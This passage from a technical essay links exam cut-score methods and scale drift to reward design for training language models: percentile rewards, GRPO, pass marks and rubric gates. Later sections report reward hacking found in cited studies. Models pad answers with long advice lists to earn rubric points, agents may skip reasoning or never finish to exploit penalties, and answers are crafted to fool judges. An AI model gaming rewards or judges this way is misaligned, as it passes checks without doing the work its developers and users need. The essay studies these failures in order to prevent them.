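If the 13 judges were a random sample of qualified people, the standard error of their average would be about 1.3 points, and a second panel's average could easily differ by two or three points. Real panels are rarely random samples. Agreement within a panel can also be misleading, because discussion sometimes pushes opinions towards an extreme.

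In 1993 a report for the National Academy of Education called the method "fundamentally flawed" because judges may be unable to form a stable picture of a borderline candidate. Cizek replied that few experiments had tested this.

The bookmark method, which researchers at CTB/McGraw-Hill developed in the 1990s, spares judges most of these estimates. The publisher tries out the questions and prints them from easiest to hardest. Each judge places a bookmark at the first question that a borderline candidate would have less than a two-thirds chance of answering correctly.

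A statistical model then turns the bookmark into a cut score. In its simplest form, the chance of a correct answer is σ(θ − b), where θ is the candidate's ability, b is the question's difficulty and σ is the same function as in the Bradley-Terry model. A candidate with probability p of answering the bookmarked question correctly has the ability

$$\theta = b + \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

With p = 2/3, the cut score lies 0.69 above the question's difficulty. Two-thirds is a convention, but it affects how many candidates pass. Suppose abilities are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the bookmarked question's difficulty equals the average ability. Then 24 per cent of candidates pass. If the panel had put the bookmark in the same place but used p = 1/2, 50 per cent would pass, and with p = 0.8 only 8 per cent would. Judges should move the bookmark to compensate, but to do so they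 must judge probabilities very precisely.

### Judging the candidates

Many teachers find it easier to say whether a student they know is competent than to estimate probabilities for an imaginary one. In the contrasting-groups method, teachers sort their students into competent and not yet competent, without using the test. Examiners then set the cut score at the test score where half of the students are in the competent group. If teachers judged 30 per cent of students with scores near 55 competent, 50 per cent near 60 and 75 per cent near 65, the cut score would be 60.

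The cut score depends on how teachers classify doubtful cases. *Standard Setting Issues and Methods* (Shepard, 1980) shows that it rises if they put most of these students in the lower group. The paper also describes a study of New Jersey's eleventh-grade mathematics test in which the two groups overlapped so much that everyone passed under the resulting cut score. One possible reason is that the weakest students had already left school, so teachers labelled students "not competent" who would have seemed marginal had the others stayed.

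Another option is to find only the borderline students and use their median score, but there are often too few of them. Borderline regression avoids this problem, and medical schools often use it for practical examinations. An examiner watches a student treat a patient, fills in a checklist and separately gives an overall rating, such as 0 for a fail, 1 for borderline, 2 for a pass and 3 for good. The school fits a straight line to all the students' results. If the line is

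$$\text{checklist score} = 44 + 11 \times \text{rating}$$

the cut score is 55, the predicted score for a borderline rating. Every student helps to fix the line, so two or three borderline performances are enough. The overall ratings remain judgements, however, and an examiner who expects more of a borderline student will produce a higher cut score.

### How far the methods disagree

In 1976 Barbara Andrew and James Hecht asked eight judges to set a cut score for a 180-question professional examination by two methods. Under Nedelsky's method, judges cross out the wrong options that a borderline candidate would recognise and assume the candidate guesses at random among the rest, so a question with three options left counts as one-third of a mark. Under Robert Ebel's method, judges sort questions by relevance and difficulty and estimate a success rate for each category. The same judges set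 the cut score at 46 per cent with Nedelsky's method and 69 per cent with Ebel's.

Glass estimated that 63 per cent of candidates would pass at the lower mark and only 7 per cent at the higher one. This estimate is based on the average candidate answering half the questions correctly, which is low for people who have completed professional training. If the average were 75 per cent, with the same spread, the pass rates would be about 99 and 68 per cent. The gap would shrink from 56 points to 31, but the choice of mark would still determine whether almost a third of the candidates pass.

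Observed results show similar gaps. According to Shepard, Nedelsky's method would have failed 23 per cent of candidates in a general surgery examination, and a variant of Ebel's method would have failed 46 per cent. This is partly because Nedelsky's method can only give a question a value of 100 per cent or at most 50, and judges seldom choose 100.

Boards have sometimes used these differences. The committee for the American licensing examination in landscape architecture switched from Angoff's method to Nedelsky's because state boards expected more candidates to pass.

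### Are cut scores arbitrary?

Glass used this kind of disagreement in a 1978 *Journal of Educational Measurement* article that grew out of the monograph *Standards and Criteria*. He concluded that every known way of deriving a cut score is "either blatantly arbitrary or derives from a set of arbitrary premises".

Glass argues against the idea of minimal competence. Skills such as typing form a continuum, and whatever minimum speed an examiner sets for secretaries, some slower typist will be doing the job well. Glass also argues that statistical methods only move the arbitrary choice to a step where it is harder to see. In one experiment, 91 eighth-graders studied matrix algebra until they reached different levels of mastery. Students who reached 95 per cent did best on a later test, but those who reached 85 per cent had the best attitudes towards algebra. The "optimal" cut score therefore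 depends on how much weight someone gives to each outcome.

Arbitrary cut scores can also do practical damage. In 1975 a Florida school district replaced its definition of mental retardation, an IQ below 75, with one that required pupils to fall below several cut-offs at once. So few pupils met the new definition that in September large numbers moved into ordinary classes, where teachers had neither the training nor the materials to teach them. After a chaotic month the district restored the old rule.

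Popham replied that "arbitrary" can mean either based on judgement or chosen on a whim, and that a careful panel's cut score is arbitrary only in the first sense. Ronald Hambleton added that methods give different cut scores because they define competence differently. Shepard accepted Popham's distinction but found Hambleton's defence inadequate, because a school board that sees only the word "competent" can't tell which definition was used.

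According to Dorn's *Cut scores and democracy*, Popham and the philosopher Michael Scriven also argued that the use of cut scores in improving education justifies them, whatever their technical merits. That claim needs evidence in each case. A licensing board must pass or fail people with or without a test, so a careful cut score probably improves its decisions. A district evaluating a reading programme does not need to classify anyone and can compare average scores instead.

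Even where a cut score is necessary, candidates just above and just below it are almost indistinguishable. Examiners can compare the harm of wrongly passing a candidate with the harm of wrongly failing one to help decide where to set it. *Setting Standards and Living with Them* (Shepard, 1976) recommends being strict with doctors, because an incompetent doctor harms the public, and more lenient in classrooms, where a wrongly failed pupil may waste weeks repeating familiar work.

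Glass proposed judging change, since people who can't agree on a satisfactory reading score usually agree that a decline is bad. He admits that someone must still decide how large a decline calls for action. The proposal also requires a scale on which a given score means the same thing from year to year.

### The norms behind criteria

Testers often credit Angoff with the observation that most criteria depend on norms. In *Criterion-Referencing, Norm-Referencing, and the SAT* (Angoff, 1974), he argued that people can read the same SAT score against both a norm and a criterion without conflict. Shepard explains that norms enter criteria because judges know what to expect of a lawyer or a school leaver only from seeing what other people manage. Similarly, nobody would have called Einstein a genius if everyone could work out the theory of relativity.

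Some standards that look like criteria are actually norms. Arizona once required school leavers to read at a grade level of 9.0, which is defined as the median score of pupils starting ninth grade. California set the pass mark of an examination for leaving school early at the median score of graduating seniors. Shepard defends California's choice by arguing that if a panel had studied the questions and chosen a mark that three-quarters of graduating seniors would fail to reach, everyone would have rejected it as too hard for an examination meant to let capable students leave early.

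Judges who lack such information can misjudge badly. Michigan labelled some objectives in reading and mathematics "minimal", then found that no district in the state had attained them. Shepard therefore recommends giving judges representative results, because the students they remember may be unusual. Rubric writers are in a similar position. The EvalGen study suggests that their idea of an acceptable answer comes partly from the answers they happen to see.

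A norm and a criterion still differ when people use a population to choose a standard, because the standard can stay fixed afterwards. California based its pass mark on a representative sample of seniors, and the mark did not change with the abilities of whoever took the examination on a given day.

### Mixing the two kinds of standard

Some methods openly use both kinds of information. In Willem Hofstee's method, judges give four numbers: the highest cut score they would require even if everyone reached it, the lowest they would accept even if nobody reached it, and the highest and lowest acceptable failure rates. Hofstee thought the lowest acceptable failure rate should perhaps be above zero, because later students would adapt to an examination that nobody fails.

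Suppose the judges' average ranges are 55 to 70 for the cut score and 5 to 30 per cent for the failure rate. On a graph of failure rate against cut score, the examiners draw a straight line from (55, 30) to (70, 5). They also plot a curve showing the percentage of candidates who would actually fail at each cut score. They set the cut score where the line meets this curve.

If scores are normally distributed with a mean of 72 and a standard deviation of 10, the cut score is 62.6 and 17 per cent fail. The table shows the result if the next group averages 77, alongside the results of keeping either the cut score or the failure rate fixed.

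| Rule | New cut score | New failure rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the cut score | 62.6 | 7 |
| Keep the failure rate | 67.6 | 17 |
| Hofstee | 65.5 | 13 |

The cut score should stay where it was if the new candidates know more, but rise by five marks if the questions were five marks easier. Hofstee's method raises it by about three in either case, because no one can tell from the scores alone which explanation is right. The method can also fail to produce a cut score. If the average were 90, only 2 per cent would fall below 70, and the line would never meet the curve.

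The Cohen method, which Janke Cohen-Schotanus and Cees van der Vleuten proposed for medical schools in 2010, bases the cut score on the scores of the best students. A typical version sets it at 60 per cent of the score at the 95th percentile, sometimes after a correction for guessing. In the example, the 95th percentile is 88.4, so the cut score is 53 without that correction. The reasoning is that the best students perform at much the same level every year, so a drop in their scores probably means the test was harder. If only weaker students improve, the cut score stays the same and more of them pass. If everyone improves by five marks, the cut score rises by three.

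### Carrying a standard forward

Two groups that take different versions of a test may score differently because one version is harder or because one group is weaker. To separate these causes, examiners need something that both groups have done, so they usually include anchor items, which are questions that appear unchanged in both versions.

Suppose last year's candidates averaged 60 on the test and 14 out of 20 on the anchor items. This year's candidates averaged 58 on a new version and 15 on the same anchor items. If one extra point on the anchor items goes with three extra points on the old test, this year's candidates would have averaged about 63 on it. They averaged 58 on the new version, so the new version is about five points harder, and a pass mark of 65 on the old test becomes 60 on the new one. Without the anchor items, the drop from 60 to 58 would have looked like a small decline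 in ability.

Testers call this conversion linking, or equating when the two scores become interchangeable. The aim, according to *A Matter of Indifference* (Center for Assessment, 2019), is that it shouldn't matter to candidates which version they take. Equating is especially important for professional certification because fairness requires the passing level to stay constant, as *The Behavior of Linking Items in Test Equating* (Haertel, 2004) points out. Equating preserves the standard the panel chose but doesn't correct a bad one.

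### How small errors accumulate

Each link contains some error, because it comes from a limited number of candidates and questions. A programme that links every new version to the previous one carries the old errors along and adds a new one each time. If the errors are independent and each has a standard deviation of e, the total error after n links has a standard deviation of

$$e\sqrt{n}$$

Random errors of two points per link come to ten points after 25 links. Errors in a consistent direction grow faster, so a bias of half a point per link adds up to 12.5 points over the same chain. Dorans and Haberman (2011), in *Sources of Score Scale Inconsistency*, warn that random errors can produce substantial score drift even in a well-run programme with large samples.

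Modu and Stern (1975) measured this drift in *The Stability of the SAT Score Scale*. They linked SAT versions from 1963 and 1966 directly to one from 1973, skipping the versions in between, and compared the results with the official conversions. Under the direct link, candidates who took the test in December 1973 would have scored 14 points lower on the verbal section and 17 points lower in mathematics. The same score had therefore become easier to earn, although each link in the chain had used the same procedures as the direct link. Modu and Stern could not identify the cause.

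Fourteen points is small on a scale from 200 to 800, but it matters near a cut score. If the standard deviation is 100, a college that once admitted the top half of candidates would now admit about 56 per cent of an equally able group with the same cut score. Comparisons over time are also less reliable, because a real fall of 14 points in verbal ability would not have appeared in the averages.

*A Scale Drift Study* (Liu, Curley and Low, 2009) found that the verbal scale drifted upwards between 1994 and 2001, while the mathematics scale drifted downwards by a similar amount. *The Stability of the Score Scales for the SAT Reasoning Test* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2012) found that the reading and mathematics scales drifted upwards by at most five points on average from 2005 to 2010, which random errors could explain. The writing scale rose by 11 points, which probably had another cause.

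One remedy is to link each new version of a test to several old ones, so that no single error is passed on in full. *Multiple Linking in Equating and Random Scale Drift* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2011) tested single links on data from 44 SAT administrations and found that the resulting score conversions moved further from the official ones as the chain grew. The researchers describe this as a random walk, in which each step starts where the last one ended and nothing corrects the earlier errors.

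### Comparable outcomes in England

English pupils take GCSE examinations at about 16. The exam boards publish the papers afterwards, so they can't reuse questions as secret anchor items. For many years, senior examiners set grade boundaries mainly by comparing pupils' work with that of earlier years. The share of high grades rose for more than two decades, and nobody could say how much of the rise came from better learning and how much from generous examiners.

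From about 2010, Ofqual, the exams regulator, countered this grade inflation with a policy called "comparable outcomes". The exam boards predict a year group's results from its earlier attainment, which for GCSEs has usually meant national tests at age 11. They then set grade boundaries so that the results come close to the prediction, and examiners check the work at those boundaries.

A simplified example shows the calculation. Suppose that in a reference year 60 per cent of pupils with high scores at age 11 earned at least a grade 7, compared with 15 per cent of those with middle scores and 2 per cent of those with low scores. If this year's group is 30 per cent high, 45 per cent middle and 25 per cent low, the prediction is

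$$0.30 \times 60 + 0.45 \times 15 + 0.25 \times 2 \approx 25\%$$

The boards set the boundary for grade 7 at the mark that about 25 per cent of the group reached. If the paper was unusually hard, the boundary falls. The policy also protects pupils who take a new qualification in its first year, when scores usually dip because teachers don't yet know it well. Testers call this dip and the later recovery the sawtooth effect.

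The policy's weakness is that grades can't reflect a change in what pupils learn between 11 and 16. If schools taught mathematics much better, marks would rise, but so would the grade boundaries, and the share of pupils getting each grade would stay near the prediction.

### The National Reference Test

Ofqual introduced the National Reference Test in 2017 to detect such changes. Each February and March, a sample of pupils about to take their GCSEs answers questions in English or mathematics. More than 13,500 pupils from 350 schools took part in 2026, according to Ofqual's *National Reference Test annual statement 2026* (2026). Pupils have little reason to prepare, which limits the kind of coaching that inflated American school scores in the 1980s.

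The National Reference Test has eight booklets in each subject, and every question appears in two of them. Analysts use this overlap, together with questions that return from year to year, to put all the pupils on one scale (Burge and Benson, 2026, *National Reference Test results digest 2026*). They find the ability level that matches each grade boundary in the 2017 GCSE results, then estimate what percentage of each later group reaches that level. The standard is therefore based on a norm, the 2017 results, but stays fixed for later groups. The analysts also fit all ten years together in a single model and re-estimate the earlier results every year, so comparisons between years don't depend on a chain of separate links.

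The anchor questions still need checking. In 2026, pupils' performance on two English reading questions changed differently from the rest. Markers had applied a different standard to one of them, and stories in the news may have influenced the answers to the other. The analysts stopped using either question to link the years.

The table gives the estimated percentage of pupils at or above the 2017 standard for each of two grades. Most of the 95 per cent confidence intervals extend about 1.2 to 1.7 percentage points either side of the estimate.

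| Year | English, grade 4 | English, grade 7 | Mathematics, grade 4 | Mathematics, grade 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 69.9 | 16.8 | 70.7 | 19.9 |
| 2019 | 66.0 | 16.7 | 73.2 | 22.6 |
| 2020 | 68.3 | 18.4 | 74.5 | 24.4 |
| 2023 | 66.1 | 17.5 | 70.1 | 20.0 |
| 2024 | 65.1 | 16.2 | 70.8 | 22.3 |
| 2025 | 66.9 | 18.3 | 70.8 | 22.2 |
| 2026 | 66.1 | 17.6 | 71.6 | 23.9 |

The table shows two statistically significant changes between 2017 and 2026, the rise in mathematics at grade 7 and the fall in English at grade 4. Ofqual acted only on the rise, telling the exam boards to set lower boundaries for grades 5 to 9 in mathematics than they otherwise would have, so that slightly more pupils received the higher grades. Ofqual's *The 2026 National Reference Test* (2026) describes the rise as "a genuine improvement in what students know, understand and can do".

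Ofqual had made no such adjustment in 2019, 2024 or 2025, although the mathematics results were significantly above the 2017 level in those years too. In 2019 it attributed the increase to the sawtooth effect, because 2017 was the first year of the new GCSEs. In 2024 and 2025 it wanted more evidence of a lasting trend.

For English, Ofqual decided that the decline was not yet clear and sustained enough to justify raising the boundaries. Pupils in 2026 reported making less effort on the test than those in 2017, but according to Ofqual's analysis this explains only part of the fall. From the results in the table, it is hard to see why Ofqual judged the trend to be sustained in mathematics but not in English. The English figure for grade 4 has stayed between 65 and 67 per cent since 2022, about three to five points below where it started. The mathematics figure for grade 7 rose until 2020, fell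 back to its starting level by 2023 and then rose again. Its gain since 2019, the comparison that best avoids the sawtooth effect, is only 1.3 points, within the margin of error.

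## When does training need a fixed pass mark?

A percentile reward counts how often an answer loses to other answers and ignores how badly it loses. It therefore can't fail a bad answer when all the others are worse, whereas a licensing board can fail a dangerous surgeon even if every other candidate is worse.

Suppose policy A's answers always have a raw reward of 6. Policy B's answers score 7 in 60 per cent of cases and −100 in the rest. Against a reference population in which every answer scores 6, A ties every comparison and earns a percentile reward of 0.5. B wins 60 per cent of its comparisons and earns 0.6. Yet B's mean raw reward is 0.6 × 7 − 0.4 × 100 = −35.8.

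### A habit that wins most comparisons

Percentiles would do no harm if B could give either kind of answer to the same prompt, because they preserve the order of the answers and training would move B towards the 7s. They can do harm when the same habit produces both good and terrible results. Suppose users ask about ten combinations of medicines, four of them dangerous, and the model can't tell which. It can then only learn to be careful on all ten or confident on all ten. A careful answer, which sends the user to a pharmacist, scores 6 every time. A confident answer scores 7 on the six harmless combinations and −100 on the four dangerous ones.

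The last column of the table gives the failure rate below which each reward would favour confident answers.

| Reward | Careful | Confident | Favours confidence if it fails less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw reward | 6 | −35.8 | 0.9% |
| Log-sigmoid, threshold of 6 | −0.69 | −42.6 | 0.4% |
| Probability of beating a 6 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 32% |
| Percentile among sixes | 0.50 | 0.60 | 50% |
| Pass mark of 5 | 1.00 | 0.60 | never |

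The second row uses Wang and colleagues' transform, which keeps distances among bad answers. The third uses PAR, the method from *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025). PAR sets an answer's reward to the Bradley-Terry probability that people would prefer it to a reference answer. A narrow win then earns less than a clear one, so the extra point is worth less risk.

GRPO's division by the standard deviation has the same weakness as percentiles. In a group of four careful and four confident answers, a confident answer scores 1 point more than a careful one if the combination is harmless and 106 points less if it is dangerous. The division turns these differences into advantages of 1 and −1. The confident answer's average advantage is then 0.2, so training encourages confidence. Without the division, the average is −20.9, and training discourages it.

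A pass mark of 5 protects users here even if the judge can't measure how dangerous an answer is. But a pass mark of 6.5 would fail the careful answers, and training would favour confidence again. A pass mark also treats a score of 4 like a score of −100. *Learning from Failures* (2026) notes this about pass/fail GRPO, which gives every failure in a mixed group the same negative advantage, regardless of the error or how much of the answer was right.

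### When the size of a score misleads

Raw rewards are safer only if the answers scored −100 are really that bad. Suppose confident answers were always good, but the judge wrongly gave −100 to one in a hundred of them. Training on raw rewards would then favour the careful answers, even though they are worse.

Reward models can produce extreme scores. Niu, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Absolute to Relative* that the usual Bradley-Terry training loss keeps falling as the gap between two answers' scores grows, so without some other limit, training keeps pushing the scores apart. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns that strong optimisation can lead a model to exploit small flaws in its reward systematically, and lists bounded rewards among the remedies. A KL penalty can fail to prevent such exploitation when the reward's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning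 that a few are enormous.

Scores can also shift when the reward model keeps learning alongside the policy. *VLM-AR3L* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trained agents for robotics tasks and Minecraft this way. Its absolute reward model scored the same expert demonstration very differently at two points in training, while a model that judged progress between two moments was more consistent. The paper used a weighted sum of the two models' outputs.

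Percentiles therefore suit tasks where the scores are noisy and a bad answer does no severe harm. If a rare answer can do severe harm, the reward needs either a pass mark or scores that reliably reflect how bad an answer is. A pass mark is easier for the judge, which only has to recognise a dangerous answer, not measure the danger.

### A floor needs an acceptable answer

A pass mark can favour an acceptable answer only if the policy sometimes gives one. Suppose every substantive answer to a dangerous request scores between −8 and −3, a refusal scores 0, and the pass mark is also 0. A group of eight substantive answers contains only failures, so pass/fail GRPO makes no update. If one of the eight is a refusal, training strongly favours it. But a policy that refuses once in a thousand attempts produces a refusal in only 0.8 per cent of groups. Developers can first train the model on examples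 of refusals. After training, they can also enforce the pass mark outside the model by replacing any answer that scores below it with a refusal.

Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CoRPO*, put a floor under the group's average instead. Their advantage is

$$A_i = R_i - \max(c,\ \bar R)$$

where c is the lowest reward that counts as correct. While the group's average is below c, every failure gets a negative advantage, even the least bad one. If all the sampled answers fail, training lowers their probability and raises that of answers it didn't sample. Those could include a refusal or a correct solution, but they could also be just as bad. Once the average passes c, correct answers compete with one another as in GRPO.

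Garg and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to judge which of two solutions was correct. In one early GRPO batch, 18 per cent of the answers failed but still received positive advantages, which the floor rules out. The table shows percentage accuracy, averaged over 16 attempts.

| Training subject | Test subject | GRPO | With floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Coding | 67.1 | 65.5 |
| Coding | Mathematics | 60.2 | 61.7 |
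| Mathematics | Mathematics | 63.0 | 61.5 |
| Mathematics | Coding | 47.0 | 47.2 |

The floor lowered the score on the training subject by about 1.5 points and raised scores on the other by 1.5 and 0.2 points. It also changes the average update less than one would expect from the 18 per cent. If the program doesn't divide by the standard deviation, the floor can affect the average gap between two answers' advantages only through each answer's own share of the group mean. In a group of eight, that gap is exactly seven-eighths of the raw gap when there is no floor, and between seven-eighths and the full raw gap when there is one. The floor makes the most difference in individual groups, where it stops a failed answer from becoming more likely merely because the other samples were worse.

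### When every answer passes

A checker that runs a program's tests is criterion-referenced, because a program passes or fails regardless of how other programs do. *Rubrics as Rewards* treats such a checker as a rubric with one essential criterion. The checker provides little training signal once the policy almost always succeeds. At a pass rate of 99 per cent, 92 per cent of groups of eight contain only passes and produce no update.

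Glaser's programmed instruction aimed for this result. If the developer wants only correctness, the policy has mastered the prompt, and further updates could only change its style or add noise. If one of eight answers later fails, the signal returns, and that answer gets a large negative advantage. A reward based on ranks always produces a signal, even when the answers are equally good.

Developers have good reason to call saturation a defect, because they spend compute on answers that don't improve the model and because passing the tests may not be all they want. For example, a program can pass and still be unreadable. In that case the criterion is too narrow, and a developer can add one for readability without giving up pass marks.

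A group also gives no training signal when every answer fails, even though the model has not mastered the problem. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) found that all four answers received the same reward in 69 per cent of 800 logged groups. The paper's method scores each answer against a fixed reference, so that training still makes failed answers less likely when the whole group fails. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the best version reached 73.8 per cent, compared with 28.4 per cent for Dr. GRPO. With groups of eight, the scores were closer, at 85.8 and 81.7 per cent. Some of the difference may come from step size, because advantages of +1 and −1 would make the average update 2.7 times as large as Dr. GRPO's in groups of four.

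Niu and colleagues report the opposite. Replacing GRPO's group mean with a fixed baseline of 0.5 lowered performance, and accuracy declined late in training. This instability may arise because a fixed baseline keeps reinforcing every passing answer long after the policy has learned to pass. Together, the two results suggest that fixed baselines help mainly when groups are small and successes are rare.

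### Adding ranks to correctness

Niu and colleagues found that, on problems of medium difficulty, the share of prompts with both correct and incorrect answers fell from about 60 per cent at the start of training to below 40 per cent later. Their method, Reinforcement Learning with Relative Rewards (RLRR), ranks the answers within a group, so the group remains useful even when its answers are all correct or all incorrect.

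A ranking model orders four answers at a time. For mathematics and logic, the program then re-ranks the whole group, placing correct answers first and, among these, much shorter answers above longer ones. The pure version of RLRR converts rank alone into evenly spaced rewards from 1 (best) to 0 (worst), as ArenaRL does.

The hybrid version adds a small bonus to a correctness score $s_i$ of 0 or 1. The bonus depends on the rank, which runs from 1 for the best answer to G for the worst:

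$$R_i = s_i + 0.1\,\tanh\!\left(\frac{G}{\mathrm{rank}_i}-1\right)$$

In a group of eight, the bonus is 0.1 for the best answer, 0.076 for the fourth and 0 for the last. A wrong answer therefore earns at most 0.1 and a correct one at least 1.

GRPO's division by the standard deviation removes this limit. If all eight answers are correct, the division scales the small bonuses up to full size, and the lowest-ranked answer gets an advantage of −1.58. RLRR therefore clips the advantages so that a correct answer's can't fall below −0.001 and a wrong answer's can't rise above 0.001. Rank still affects the size of the update, but correctness, an absolute standard, now sets its direction.

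The table shows average accuracy, in per cent, on eight mathematics benchmarks and two sets of logic puzzles. The two models are small versions of DeepSeek-R1. DAPO is a variant of GRPO that discards unanimous groups.

| Method | 1.5B, maths | 1.5B, logic | 8B, maths | 8B, logic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 52.3 | 7.4 | 61.6 | 32.4 |
| GRPO | 53.4 | 12.5 | 62.9 | 54.3 |
| Dr. GRPO | 53.7 | 11.7 | 63.0 | 49.0 |
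| DAPO | 54.0 | 17.6 | 64.2 | 63.3 |
| RLRR, pure | 55.5 | 18.8 | 64.1 | 61.9 |
| RLRR, hybrid | 55.4 | 24.8 | 65.9 | 64.8 |

The hybrid version beat every competing method on both models. The pure version did as well in mathematics on the smaller model but fell slightly behind DAPO on the larger one. Niu and colleagues attribute its weaker results to the missing correctness score.

Better ranking explains only a small part of RLRR's gain over GRPO. In an ablation on four benchmarks, GRPO averaged 36.3 per cent and RLRR 38.0. A version that put correct answers first but otherwise ordered them at random reached 37.5. The random order contains no information about quality, but with clipping, training still makes some answers in an all-correct group more likely and some in an all-wrong group less likely. Much of RLRR's benefit may therefore come from its absolute standard. The advantage over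 GRPO disappeared with groups of 16, where both methods averaged 55.4 per cent in mathematics.

Writing has no correctness check, so the researchers used the pure version for it. Converting two existing reward models' scores to ranks raised Qwen3-1.7B's WritingBench score from 72.9 to 73.6 and from 73.1 to 74.7. With the new ranking model, the score rose to 81.3. As with ArenaRL, most of the improvement came from using a judge that compared the answers side by side, not from converting scores to ranks.

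### Limits on separate rewards

A pass mark can also set the level at which training stops pursuing a reward. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-2 to continue everyday conversations using two rewards. One measured a reply's similarity to a reference reply, and the other measured whether the two had the same intent, such as asking a question. As either reward rose, a separate measure of quality first improved and then declined. The researchers call the turning point a proxy point, because beyond it the reward is no longer a useful proxy for quality.

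The paper's best method keeps the policy as close as possible to the initial model while holding each reward at its proxy point. Each reward has an adjustable weight, called a Lagrange multiplier, that rises when the reward is too low and falls when it is too high. This method gave better final quality than ordinary training on a weighted sum and was more stable in longer runs. Setting the targets 10 per cent higher or lower gave worse results. Finding the right targets required access to the true quality measure.

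Safety researchers use the same mathematics to limit harm. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states the standard problem as

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[c(x,y)] \le d$$

where r measures helpfulness, c measures harm and d is the limit. The algorithm trains on r − λc and adjusts the multiplier λ as it goes. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) extends this to several constraints, each with its own multiplier.

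Such a constraint limits the average harm, so it isn't a pass mark for each answer. With a limit of 0.5, a policy may give an answer with a harm score of 100 once in 250 times, as long as its other answers score 0. To limit rare severe failures, the developer needs a very low limit, a steeper scale for severe harm or a check on every answer.

### Gates in rubric training

Many recent rubric methods apply a gate to every answer, a criterion that removes credit earned elsewhere if the answer fails it. *CARE* (2026) multiplies the ordinary reward by zero if an answer violates any criterion that guards against reward hacking. *V-Rubrics* (2026) also withholds credit from answers that make a listed mistake.

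A veto that sets the reward to zero can be too weak to discourage harmful answers. In the medicine example, it would replace −100 with 0, and the confident habit would still earn 7 points whenever it succeeded. Training on raw rewards would then favour that habit at any failure rate below 14 per cent. With percentiles, the veto would change nothing, because −100 already has a percentile of zero. The developer has to subtract a penalty instead, and its size has to reflect the severity of the harm. To make the careful habit better, the penalty would have to exceed 0.25 at a failure rate of 40 per cent and 49 at a failure rate of 1 per cent.

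Rescaling can also let a failing answer through a gate. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* stretches the scores within a group before applying its gate, but caps them at 0.5 if every answer falls below the threshold for a criterion, so that the least bad answer doesn't get full credit. But the gate treats 0.5 as partial success and allows one partial success on an essential criterion. If the raw scores run from 0.1 to 0.3, the best answer is rescaled to 0.5 and can pass the gate.

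*Direct Reasoning Optimization* (2025) uses a rubric only to accept or reject whole groups of answers, and leaves it out of the reward. On a text-revision task and a medical task, this worked better than adding rubric scores to the reward, which taught the model to leave the text unrevised. With filtering, the share of rejected groups fell during training, so the model was learning to meet the criteria even though doing so earned no reward.

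*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) gives the clearest evidence that training can go wrong without a gate. It trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics whose criteria each added points to the total, and the model learned to earn easy points by writing long lists of advice. It answered the message "My baby has a fever" with 10,900 characters and failed both criteria that physicians had written for the case, one of which required a referral that wasn't buried in text.

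The paper's remedy, ProRubric, bundles related criteria and gives credit for a bundle only if the answer meets all of them. An answer also loses that credit if it triggers the bundle's failure clause, for example by delaying urgent care. Suppose a bundle contains one hard criterion, which the policy meets 10 per cent of the time, and two easy ones, which it meets 90 per cent of the time. If these chances are independent, a gain of one percentage point on the hard criterion raises the expected credit by 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 per cent of the bundle's weight, while the same gain on an easy one raises it by 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 per cent. With an equally weighted sum, either gain would raise it by a third of a per cent.

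The next table compares several ways to combine the criteria. Coverage is the score on detailed criteria like those used in training. Appropriateness is the score on separate criteria that physicians agreed on.

| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Original criteria in bundles | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
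| ProRubric with partial credit | 36.3 | 35.1 |
| ProRubric with a single bundle | 36.9 | 33.5 |
| One overall score for the whole list | 36.7 | 34.9 |

Partial credit worked about as well as strict bundles, so the strict pass mark was probably not what helped. In all the successful versions, though, no criterion earns points by itself. Strictness also wastes samples. With a single bundle, all the answers within about two-thirds of the sampled groups got the same reward, so the model learned nothing from those groups. Every model trained with one of these rewards still scored far below the untrained model on appropriateness. ProRubric still adds up points across bundles, and the answers of the model trained with it grew to about three times their original length.

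### Minimal compliance and gaming

Critics of fixed thresholds argue that they don't reward a policy for doing better than the minimum. In constrained training, this follows from the mathematics. *Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning* (2025) tracked the multiplier on a harm limit, which rose while the policy exceeded the limit and fell once the policy met it. A looser limit produced more helpful but less harmless models.

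*Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) shows how closely a policy can follow such a limit. It maximised safety while requiring an average helpfulness score of at least −0.6473. Helpfulness rose from −0.8867 to −0.6479 on the training data, almost exactly the minimum. Safety improved from −1.90 to −1.60. Whether this is a good result depends on whether the minimum describes all the helpfulness users need or was chosen for convenience. Examination panels face the same problem when they set a cut score.

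Policies can also pass a check without doing what it was meant to ensure. *RUBAS* (2026), which trains agents to act safely, subtracts 0.6 when the final response contains no reasoning, because a policy might omit its reasoning to satisfy the safety criteria. A run that hits the length limit before finishing scores −0.5, so an agent that would earn no rubric points and show no reasoning does slightly better by never finishing. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) separates required criteria from those that can only add or only subtract points. It also monitored training for answers that met the wording of the criteria but had no substance, or that exploited the judge's known biases.

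A pass mark is only as reliable as the judge that applies it. The judge in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* was 95 per cent accurate on ordinary answers, but it wrongly gave credit in 18 per cent of cases when answers were written to fool it. That rate rose to 22 per cent when the judge could see the correct answer.

In the sky example, a pass mark of 3 fails the wrong answer, A, and passes both B and C. Training with a KL penalty then almost eliminates A but leaves B four times as likely as C, as it was at the start. This is fine if B is good enough. A developer who wants the fuller answer, C, can rank the answers that pass, as the hybrid version of RLRR does. Ranking gives C an advantage over B, but it also restores the incentive to exploit whatever the judge overrates, which a plain pass mark removes among passing answers.

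## How can one detect and correct a standard that has moved?

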